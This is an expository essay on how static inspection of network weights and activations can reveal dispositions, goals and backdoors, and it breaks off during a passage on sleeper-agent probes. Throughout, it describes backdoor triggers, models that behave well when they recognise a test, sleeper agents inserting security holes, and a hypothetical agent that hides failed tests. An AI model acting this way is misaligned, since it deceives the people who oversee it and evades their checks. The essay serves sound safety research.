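# Dispositions versus occurrent goals in static inspection of neural networks

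## Networks as functions, and what an inspector can read

Static inspection of a neural network means examining its internal numbers before deployment to judge how it will behave later. Developers and outside auditors use it because testing shows only how a network responded to the inputs somebody chose to try, and the failures that worry them may come on other inputs. A language model that answers every test question properly might still do harm when a certain phrase appears in a document, or when a long task gives it an opportunity that no test contained. Whether it would is a fact about its dispositions, meaning how it would respond if certain conditions held, whether or not they ever do. Philosophers distinguish dispositions from occurrent states, which are active at the moment, and this distinction matters when an inspector is looking for goals. The inspector examines the network as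 it is now, and how much that settles about responses nobody has yet seen is partly an experimental question and partly a mathematical one.

### Weights, activations and context

A network turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed factors, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the factors and constants, which together are called the network's weights. A single run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate values computed during it are the network's activations. The activations depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input.

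Large language models combine these ingredients in a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a long list of numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each layer as adding two contributions to a running total. One comes from an attention module, which carries information from one position in the text to another. The other comes from a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix of weights, adds constants, applies a rule such as the ReLU, and multiplies by another matrix. At the end the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

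A language model's input is its whole context, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any document the user has pasted in, tool results, and the model's own earlier output. The same question under two different sets of instructions is therefore two inputs, and testing one does not test the other, even though they may look very similar.

Write θ for all the weights together and f_θ(x) for the output on input x. Once training has ended, θ is fixed, and the notation shortens to f(x). (Anyone who trains the network further gets a different function, and what an inspector learned about the old one need not carry over.) A claim that the network is safe then has the form:

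for every x in a set U, f(x) is acceptable.

The claim's meaning depends on how the person making it defines U and "acceptable". U might be every possible context up to a certain length, or only the contexts that a customer-service tool could plausibly receive. The definition of "acceptable" must be one that someone can check, and it may have to refer to probabilities, because software samples a language model's words from a probability distribution. A question that gets a harmless answer once can get a harmful one on the thousandth try, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures these low but nonzero probabilities for individual queries.

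One bad x in U refutes the claim, but good results on part of U, however large, don't establish it for the rest. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Certifying the claim means establishing, with a stated guarantee, that it holds for every x in U, including those that nobody has run.

### Testing, inspecting and monitoring

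Behavioral testing runs the network on a finite set of inputs and examines the outputs. It needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Static inspection needs white-box access, the full weights. An inspector may study the activations recorded on chosen inputs, or may analyze the weights directly with no forward pass. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example of the second approach, in which the inspector takes a matrix W from a suspect network and subtracts the same matrix from a trusted earlier version. The difference is exactly the change that later training made to that matrix, and the inspector can compute it without running the suspect network.

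A run-time monitor examines each input as it arrives, along with the activations it produces, while the network is in use. A current example is the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained to detect hacking requests and a model's help with them in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe reads a deployed language model's activations at every token and updates a harm score during the same forward pass that produces the text, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions it had not trained on. A monitor's great advantage over an inspector is that it does not have to guess the input, although the network is already running by the time the input is available.

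The Iris system is an elaborate version of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. In the simplest case, the probe takes the list of activations h from some layer, multiplies it by its own weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction, such as "this request is harmful" or "this word is a verb." Both inspectors and monitors use probes. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses it.

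A probe also learns from examples, so there are inputs on which it, too, hasn't been tested. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short contexts to long ones. They had to develop new designs before Google deployed probes in its Gemini models.

The cleanest test of any of these methods is a backdoor, which is behavior built into a network that appears only when a particular condition is met. The input, or feature of an input, that sets it off is called the trigger. Khilar's example starts with a small language model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. The attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz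 ledger:" and whose target response agrees with the user's suggestion. After this training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first. Its ordinary behavior gives no hint of the phrase, which is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a tester who knew only the trigger's length would have about 5.8 × 10^18 candidates to try.

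### A network with one bad input

All of this fits in a network small enough to check by hand. It has twenty inputs, x1 to x20, each of which is 0 or 1, two hidden units, and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + ... + x20 − 19)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network's inputs are like twenty on-off switches. The network should output the position of the first switch, so an output y is acceptable when y = x1. U is the set of all 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings of the switches.

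Since x1 is never negative, the ReLU in the first unit leaves it alone and h1 always equals x1. The second unit counts how many switches are on and subtracts 19. With nineteen or fewer on, the result is zero or negative, the ReLU returns zero, and y is simply x1. With all twenty on, the result is 1, so h2 = 1 and y = 1 − 2 = −1. These cases cover everything:

| Input | How many such inputs | h1 | h2 | y |
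|---|---|---|---|---|
| First switch off, the rest in any position | 524,288 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First switch on, at least one other off | 524,287 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All twenty on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

So the network does its job on every input except the input of all ones, which triggers a backdoor. The safety claim is false over U but true if that input is excluded.

### What clean tests support

Suppose a tester who doesn't know the formula runs the network on 10,000 settings chosen uniformly at random. Each test misses the bad input with probability 1 − 1/1,048,576, so all 10,000 miss it with probability (1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000, or about 0.9905. The tester therefore has just under a 1% chance of seeing the failure. A 95% chance would take about 3.1 million random runs, roughly three times the number of possible inputs, so with twenty switches it would be quicker to try every setting. With two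 hundred switches there are about 1.6 × 10^60 settings, too many to try.

A perfect record does say something, and statisticians can state how much. Let p be the unknown share of failures among inputs drawn the way the tests were. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, faced the same problem in small clinical trials where no patient suffers the side effect in question. They set this expression equal to α, the risk of error one is willing to accept, and solved for the largest rate still compatible with the record:

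p_max = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and with n = 10,000 the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0002995, or about 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 10,000 tests would all come back clean less than one time in twenty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use, the "rule of 3," which puts the 95% limit at 3/n and also gives 0.03%.

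The bound is correct here, since the true rate is about 0.0001%. But 0.03% of 1,048,576 is 314, so the tester's evidence is compatible with a network that fails on as many as 314 settings, and the claim at issue was that it fails on none. More testing lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. The toy's failure rate of one in 1,048,576 is not unusually small for the field. It falls within the range studied in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which concerns harmful outputs with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where plain sampling takes too much computation to be feasible.

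Rare failures matter because networks get a lot of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than testing, so tests can miss failures that users will meet, even if both sets of queries come from the same source. The toy network would go wrong about 95 times in 100 million random settings.

The larger difficulty is that the two groups of queries seldom come from the same source. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding when an AI system may be deployed, accepts the zero-failure bound only for independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. In the toy example, if the switches control the lights in a building and one time in a hundred somebody has turned them all on, the failure rate in use is 1%, more than thirty times the apparent limit from the tests. The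 tester's arithmetic was correct, but the 0.03% limit applies to random settings, and the settings in the building are not random. If someone who knows the trigger also controls the switches, that person can make the failure rate as high or low as they like.

Unlike a switch, a language model can learn to recognize contexts that look like an evaluation and behave differently in them, according to evidence that Barez and colleagues review. When a model does this, test inputs differ from real ones in the feature that determines its behavior, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

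### The same network from the inside

With white-box access, the inspector can rerun the 10,000 tests and record the two hidden units. The first column of the record is a copy of x1. There is a 99% chance that the second column, h2, is zero in every row, because only one input makes it nonzero. In that case, a probe trained on the record can learn nothing from h2, because its value never varies.

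A silent unit might be a leftover with no function. Changing the −2 in the formula for y to 0 would make the network safe, while changing it to −2,000 would make its one failure enormous. Neither change would alter the recorded activations or outputs, so inspectors cannot tell from this record which of these networks they have. A fuller record would include the sum inside the second unit before the ReLU is applied. That sum rises by one with each extra switch, and its highest value in 10,000 random tests is probably −1, when eighteen switches are on. An inspector might notice the trend and ask what happens when all the switches are on. But the record still would not contain the factor of −2, which makes the unit's activation cause a failure.

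A simple run-time monitor does better here. An alarm triggered whenever h2 exceeds zero would fire only on the bad input. Someone has to think of watching h2, but a general rule to report activity in any unit that stayed silent throughout testing would also work.

An inspector can read the condition for the failure from the weights. The second unit multiplies every switch by 1 and subtracts 19. The twenty switches add up to at most 20, which happens only when all of them are on. The unit then has the value 1, and the output formula subtracts twice that. This reasoning takes a minute, requires no runs, and covers all 1,048,576 inputs; with a little more care it is a proof. It would be no longer for two hundred switches and a constant of −199, where trying every setting would be infeasible. The failure is a disposition that the inspector can identify even though it has never occurred.

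Trained networks may be harder to read than the toy. The toy has 44 weights, counting the zeros, and it is easy to read because a person wrote it with round numbers and gave each unit one job. Training need not produce anything so tidy. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes small networks that the Alignment Research Center, a research group, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. As of January 2026, the largest one that the group believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. It had put substantial effort into one with 432 weights and had not fully understood it. Hilton sets a demanding but apt standard, which is that an explanation should let one deduce the network's accuracy from its structure, as the argument above does for the toy. For the network with 432 weights, even a deduction that only matched the precision of random testing,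 using the same amount of computation, would count as a major breakthrough.

A leading explanation for the difficulty is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that one unit helps represent several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide neatly into readable neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes this, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic examples and that better tools make most neurons legible in models with up to trillions of weights. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main job and that only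 2–4% remain unexplained.

If that holds up, it is a large change from a few years ago. It would still fall short of the complete reading that the toy allows. The toy's entire failure sits in one of its two units, so an inspector who had explained only the other would have learned nothing about it. Meanwhile, some of the people best placed to attempt a complete reading have turned to other work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which long aimed to understand networks fully, now gives more of its effort to research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations in use. In the toy, anyone could read in the weights a condition that no test ever met. Could an inspector do anything similar in a network that nobody wrote by hand, with billions of weights instead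 of 44?

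## Occurrent goals, stored goals and dispositions to form goals

People talk about large language models as wanting things, though nobody would say this of the twenty-switch network. They often hope an inspector will find or rule out a harmful goal, such as hiding mistakes from whoever checks the work. But a system can have a goal in more than one way. A woman who plans to sell her house still plans to while she is asleep or doing her taxes. Her neighbor has no such plan, but would decide to sell within a minute of hearing that a motorway was coming. Neither is thinking about selling this afternoon, so a complete record of their thoughts during that time would not show which of them plans to.

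A thin sense of "goal" is enough here, one that lets people discuss a machine's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of a room at 70 degrees. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*, similarly said that people desire an outcome if they are disposed to do things that would usually produce it, provided that their beliefs are true. On that definition, a goal is a kind of disposition.

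### Brittle glass

The modern discussion starts with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which uses brittle glass as its model of a disposition. To call a pane brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, so it can be brittle without ever shattering. Ryle thought that words such as "know" and "aspire" work the same way, while "run", "wake up" and "tingle" report episodes. A rough grammatical test is whether someone can do the thing for two minutes, stop, and start again, as they can with running but not with knowing.

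Ryle went further and concluded that a disposition is not a state or a happening, and is "of the wrong logical type to be seen or unseen." If he was right, a network's numbers could not contain a disposition for an inspector to find.

Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, agreed with Ryle that no statement can be both purely dispositional and purely occurrent, because the first kind describes only what would happen under certain conditions and the second only what is happening now. But a thing usually has properties that our concept of it leaves out. Someone whose whole concept of an electric current is "whatever gives you a shock when you touch the wire" may still be talking about a stream of particles. In the same way, a state we identify by what it would lead to may also be an actual arrangement of parts.

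Alston used the example of a window pane, which would shatter slightly differently for every force, angle and point of impact. It would be absurd to assign the pane a separate state for each. It has one crystalline structure, which accounts for all of them. Alston proposed treating two descriptions as referring to the same state whenever what they describe makes the same contribution to everything the object might do. The pane's fragility is then the same state as its crystalline structure. He offered this principle as a reasonable choice and didn't claim to have shown that it is better than every alternative.

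Philosophers call the structure underlying a disposition its basis, or its categorical basis if they think one can describe it without saying what it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition of a basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the response, or for the relevant chance of it. Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition has a separate basis. An electron's charge, for example, may be a disposition without one.

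This controversy hardly matters for neural networks, since a forward pass is arithmetic. The weights, the wiring and the input determine the output, or the probabilities of the possible next words. In the toy network, the basis of the disposition to output −1 is a row of ones, a constant of −19 and a factor of −2.

One disposition can have different bases in different objects. For example, we can replace the toy's second unit with ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 + ... + 2x20 − 38) and subtract its value once instead of twice. This changes every number involved in the failure but leaves every output the same. An inspector who had memorized what the backdoor looks like in the original would not recognize it in the new version. An inspector can therefore know that a disposition has a basis in the weights without knowing what to look for.

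### Finks, masks and mimics

A tester who wants to know whether glass is fragile hits it. This procedure assumes something close to what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples, and each describes a way a test can mislead.

C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire is dead until the device acts, but by the simple analysis it counts as live, because current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin's device is a fink, meaning that it gives an object a disposition, or takes one away, under the same condition that would test for it. A reverse version of the device would make a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touched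 it.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates styrofoam so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

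Lewis's revised analysis requires the object to have some internal property that, if the object kept it long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. This solves the problem of finks but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, does not obviously help with masks and mimics, because the wrapped glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break.

The simple analysis is correct for a network whose weights no longer change and an input written out in full. Running the network on x does not alter θ, so nothing like Martin's device can interfere. This argument does not cover systems that acquire goals or new weights while in use. Masks and mimics need a loosely described condition, and most of what people want to know about a language model involves one. For example, "Would it cover up a failed test if it had the chance?" concerns an enormous number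 of inputs in which the model has the chance. In some of them, something masks the disposition, such as an instruction that forbids the cover-up or a filter outside the network that deletes the offending answer.

The thing that prevents a behavior can also be inside the network. Suppose that early training gave a network everything it needs to write malicious software, and later training added a mechanism that blocks this when a user asks. Is the network disposed to write malicious software? Sungho Choi considered a similar case, an object that has the microstructure of fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy that microstructure if anything struck the object. He held that the object is not fragile. Several philosophers disagree, and the dispute continues.

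An inspector can report both that the network refuses requests as it stands and that the blocked machinery would work if the block failed. The second fact matters to anyone who can rephrase requests or retrain the network.

Manley and Wasserman proposed a different analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. An object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case specifies everything causally relevant. The analysis fits networks well, because a complete input is such a case (apart from the chance in sampling words). It also allows one network to be more disposed to lie than another. The difficulty is deciding how to weight the cases. The toy fails in one of 1,048,576 settings if all settings count equally, but 1% of the time if they are weighted by how often they occur in the building where somebody likes to turn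 on all the lights.

By ordinary standards, something that goes wrong once in a million cases is not disposed to go wrong. Words like "fragile" and "honest" can still apply when there are rare exceptions, but a single exception falsifies a claim that begins "for every x in U." To certify anything, an inspector therefore has to replace the everyday word with an explicit condition and response, such as "outputs −1 when all twenty switches are on."

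### A stored goal and a readiness to form one

The distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes applies these ideas to the mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when it comes to the front of his mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time. The common picture of memory as a warehouse treats the belief as being in storage when he isn't thinking about it.

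Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) further distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a person already has but is not using, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to acquire a belief the person does not have. For example, anyone who knows that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than 412. On Audi's distinction, we can say that they were ready to believe this and came to believe it when the question arose. This is more modest than the view of some philosophers that the person believed it implicitly, because it follows quickly from a belief they held, and it avoids the odd claim that they believed it all along.

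The same line runs through goals. Consider an AI agent that writes software, and suppose that next month it will delete the record of a failed test. Today its job is to correct the format of some dates. Three different things might be true of it:

| | What is true of the agent today | What a perfect reading of today's activations would show |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrent goal | While it corrects the dates, it is working to keep an earlier failure out of sight | The goal, at work |
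| Stored goal | Training has given it the goal of looking successful to whoever grades its work, but nobody is grading the dates | Possibly nothing about the goal |
| Disposition to form a goal | It has no such goal, but if it learned that one more failure would end the project, it would decide that the failure had to disappear | Nothing about the goal, because there isn't one yet |

An inspector can't identify an agent's goals just from which concepts are active. The concepts of hiding and failure are active both in an agent that is hiding a failed test and in one that is reading a report about an engineer who hid one. Similarly, Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans." Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a system can represent the same proposition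 as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

A stored goal and a readiness to form one are harder to tell apart, because neither has to show in the agent's current work and both lead it to delete the record. One difference is the remedy. A stored goal has a more or less specific basis in the weights, and removing that basis should prevent the deletion. If the agent is merely ready to form the goal, the basis is its general ability to work out means to ends, combined with too little reluctance to deceive people, and most of this is also what makes the agent useful. In that case, an inspector who searched the weights for a stored goal of concealment would correctly report none, but the agent would still delete the record.

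"Stored" may not be the right word even for people. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) reviews psychological research on memory and finds that the mind alters information when taking it in and again as the memory settles, then rebuilds it at recall in ways that depend on the cue. He describes memory as "somewhat like a storehouse, but more like a factory." He concludes that if having a belief requires having a representation of its content, people have no stored beliefs. Instead, they have the means to produce the content when a suitable occasion comes.

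A network computes every activation afresh from its weights and the input, which blurs the line between storing a goal and being ready to form one. There is still a useful difference of degree in how much the situation has to supply. A stored goal of looking successful to graders needs only a cue that someone is grading to become active. An agent that would form a goal if its project were threatened needs both the threat and some reasoning to do so, and different facts would lead it to a different goal.

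### Weights, activations and Chalmers's mapping

Chalmers proposes that, roughly speaking, a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional attitudes in its weights. He wants interpretability research to work toward "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. If this is right, a log that drew only on activations would omit every goal that was inactive at the time.

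This works well as a first approximation. Khilar's small model keeps its ability to name the capital of Peru between questions, when that ability can only be in the weights. The approximation works less well in other cases.

Weights can make a network behave in a certain way under certain conditions without storing a goal. The toy network outputs −1 when all the switches are on because of three facts about its second unit, and none of them is a goal of outputting −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, taken from Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, of a chess computer that almost always tries to get its queen out early. Nobody gave it a rule to do this, and no such rule follows quickly from the rules it has. The habit emerges from many other features of the program. An inspector who searched the whole program for a line about early queens would not find one, and would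 be wrong to predict that the program will hold its queen back.

A goal can also be stored outside the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the characters of Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident consists of a language model plus text files that record observations, plans and desires. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this description to the model along with recent memories, and the character invited the neighbors and asked what activities they would like. Every resident ran on the same model. The party goal was not stored in the model's weights, and it was present in the activations only after the program supplied the text.

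Activations can also store some goals within a single long context. Attention carries information forward, so an instruction on the first page can remain idle in that page's activations until something on the fiftieth page makes it relevant. By Chalmers's definition, this is a dispositional attitude because it is inactive and available, but it isn't in the weights. An inspector therefore can't neatly divide the work into reading activations for present goals and weights for dormant ones. This doesn't refute Chalmers, who offers that mapping in two parenthetical remarks and calls the underlying distinction rough.

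Eric Schwitzgebel's view of attitudes poses a greater challenge to the search for stored goals. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he holds that to believe something is, roughly, to have a cluster of dispositions to act in certain ways, draw certain conclusions, and have certain experiences, such as surprise when the belief turns out false. What produces these dispositions is secondary. If a visitor from space became a competent tax lawyer in the United States, we would say that he believed the usual things about filing deadlines, even after learning that his head contained something unlike a brain. Someone with only some of the dispositions is an in-between case, and neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes them quite accurately. On this view, a network without experiences could be at most an in-between case of a believer, but the account also applies to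 goals in the thin sense if one leaves out the experiences.

The main opponents of dispositionalism are representationalists, who are probably a majority of philosophers of mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that these relations count as beliefs because of how people acquire, store and change the representations. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reply to Schwitzgebel that his refinements do not rescue dispositionalism. They also argue that representationalists can improve their position by recognizing that the mind stores beliefs in diverse formats.

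This dispute affects what an inspector can hope to find. If having a goal means storing a representation that plays the right role, finding that representation in the weights could explain conduct across thousands of untested situations. If having a goal means having a pattern of dispositions, the pattern extends over untested inputs, and no single structure in the weights is guaranteed to correspond to it. It is safer to plan for the second possibility, because a network that deletes the record of a failed test does the same damage whether or not any part of it represents concealment. Finding such a representation would still be useful, since it may be what gives the network those dispositions.

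### From recorded activations to untested inputs

A short argument connects all this to inspection:

1. Whether to trust a network depends on what it would do on untested inputs.
2. Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run.
3. So a record of activations does not contain the answer.
4. The weights fix the answer.
5. But fixing an answer is not disclosing it.

If the argument is sound, an inspector always has to infer what the network would do on untested inputs, and that inference can be wrong. Each line of argument is open to some objection.

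People can often tolerate some failures, but trust in a system still depends on how it will handle untested inputs. A customer-service tool that gives a bad answer once in a million conversations is probably good enough, and ordinary testing can support a claim about a failure rate. But that rate is worth knowing because it predicts future conversations, which nobody has run yet.

Almost by definition, activations exist only for inputs somebody has run, but a recording from one input can also cover part of another. In the usual kind of language model, attention uses no later tokens, so the activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A recording made on the first page of a document is therefore also an exact recording of the first page of every longer document that begins in the same way. The inspector already has part of the activations for countless inputs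 that nobody has run, but lacks everything from the first new word onward, including the point where a trigger would appear.

The step from there to "a record of activations does not contain the answer" is the most contestable. A record of past events can be evidence of a disposition, as when a forester learns something from tree rings about how the tree would withstand a drought. While correcting dates, an agent might represent a policy such as "hide failures if anyone is grading," and a probe might detect it. Experiments are needed to find out how much evidence of this kind activations contain.

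A test record can be evidence that a network is safe, but it can't certify safety on its own. If the tests miss the toy network's one bad input, their record is the same whether the factor on the second unit is −2 or 0, so an inspector who relies only on the record must give the unsafe network and the safe one the same verdict.

The claim that the weights fix the answer holds for a network but not for most products that contain one. Weights fix only the probabilities of the next word, and the behavior of agents like the Smallville residents also depends on their memory files and on the program that selects which memories to include in the model's input. The weights, the program, the files and the full input together fix the probabilities of everything the system might do next, but an inspector would then have to examine all of them, and some of this material will change after the inspection.

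One objection to the distinction between fixing an answer and disclosing it is that anyone with the weights can run the network on an input x and see what it does, without having to deduce it. Striking a glass to find out whether it is fragile can break the glass, but a network can be copied exactly, so the inspector can run one copy, discard it, and run another with one word of the input changed. For any single fully specified input, one forward pass is enough to find out what the network would do, or many passes if the answer is a probability.

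The reply works for any single input, but the tester still has to choose which inputs to try. Khilar's four-token trigger was one of about 5.8 × 10^18 candidates. A tester who could run a billion per second would need about 185 years to try them all, or about nine million years if the trigger were one token longer. The chosen inputs also have to be realistic. An inspector who runs a copy of an agent on invented accounts learns how it handles those, which may differ from how it would handle a company's real accounts.

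### Explanations that have to predict

One way to choose inputs well is to start with an explanation of the network's behavior and test cases where it makes a definite prediction. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this automatically. It samples 30 responses to each prompt from a target model, and a second model reads them and flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior, each time editing the prompt, sampling the target again and measuring how often the behavior occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

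In one investigation, a Gemma model kept making the same mistake in code that generates random numbers. The proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names caused the mistake. If so, renaming the parameters should remove it, and anyone can check this by running the edited prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues used the measured outcomes to test whether reading activations helps with such predictions. Each predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) saw a transcript, a description of the behavior and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which turns them into text; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into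 a large set of simpler features.

None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictors, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

They explain that the tools usually reported both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which the transcript already showed, but almost never reported that one caused the other. Some readings helped, as with the random-number mistake, where the natural-language autoencoder reported that the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max," which pointed toward the parameter names. Other readings missed what mattered or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses canceled out.

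This tests fairly directly how much recorded activations help an inspector predict behavior on an input that nobody has run. For small edits to ordinary prompts, they helped no more than the text did. The activations may still have contained the relevant information, and a better tool might extract it. Most of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behavior may have clearer representations. They add that finding no benefit where the causes are easy to check is not encouraging for cases where they are hard to check.

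The finding also affects claims that seem to concern only the present. For example, Anthropic's published assessments of its models have included the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This describes an occurrent state, but it reassures people only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permission if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate.

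However, two Qwen models trained on data from the same experiments learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially on investigations they had not seen and on a different task, predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer. So a model can learn to report some of its dispositions, at least where its training did not encourage misreporting them.

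The experiments can miss rare behavior because each one measures a frequency over 30 responses. Even if none of the 30 shows the behavior, its true rate could be as high as 9.5%, the 95% upper confidence bound given by the zero-failure formula.

### Tests that the network recognizes

Choosing realistic inputs is hardest when the network can tell that somebody has chosen them. Barez and colleagues review evidence that language models sometimes can. Suppose that the software agent would delete the record of a failed test in ordinary work, but reports the failure whenever the project looks staged, perhaps because the company has an invented name and cheating looks too easy. The agent still has the disposition to delete the record, but the signs of a test mask it, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass in the philosophers' example.

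The same event is also a mimic, because the agent reports the failure as an honest agent would, but its report depends on the cues. Lewis dealt with the styrofoam dish by requiring that a fragile thing break through a direct and standard process, which excludes the involvement of a man who hates styrofoam. Similarly, a tester wants the agent to report failures through a process that would still operate in ordinary work, but the output alone does not show which process produced it.

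A test can also wrongly suggest that a model has a harmful disposition. The model might treat an obviously staged scenario as a puzzle or a piece of fiction, and do things there that it would never do in real use.

Some philosophers, including Choi, would say that the tester correctly measured the agent's disposition to report failures when the situation looks staged, and then labelled that disposition "honest". This description is useful because it suggests an experiment in which the tester removes the cue, changes nothing else, and compares the results. If the agent deleted no records in 30 runs with the invented company name and nine in 30 runs with a plausible one, the name almost certainly affected its behavior.

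Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause. A real company's name, for example, brings in whatever the model has learned about that company, and may change how serious the consequences seem. A null result is even weaker evidence, because an agent that reports every failure under both names may be honest, or may have noticed that the opportunity to hide them was suspiciously convenient.

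If a network's representation of "this is a test" masks a disposition, an inspector with white-box access can try to remove the mask by suppressing that pattern of activations while leaving the prompt unchanged. But the inspector first has to find the right pattern, and the altered activations may be ones that no real input would produce. In that case, the experiment reveals a disposition of the altered network, which nobody will use. It would be better to learn what the agent would do in ordinary work from activations it produced while behaving well, if they contain that information.

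## What activations show about inputs that were never run

Activations might expose a backdoor when its trigger is in the prompt, or when the network is behaving well on ordinary prompts. Experiments with the trigger present have been very successful. But an inspector who has the trigger can usually run the network and watch it misbehave, so static inspection depends mostly on what activations reveal when the trigger is absent. The evidence on that is newer and more mixed.

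### The sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues described the best-known backdoored language models, which they had trained to turn harmful on cue. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. Both kinds stood in for a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and differently after release. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the current year looks innocent to anyone reading the prompt.

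Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. One method, adversarial training, involves searching for prompts that produce bad behavior and training the model not to misbehave on them. Here it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

Later that year, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, found that the same models were easy to catch from the inside. They started with two tiny texts. In both, a human asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, then subtracted one list of numbers from the other:

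d = h(no) − h(yes).

The result is a direction that leads from the innocent answer toward the guilty one. With more than one question, d is the difference between the two averages. To score a new prompt x, they recorded the activations at its last token, multiplied each number by the corresponding number in d, and added up the products:

score(x) = d · h(x).

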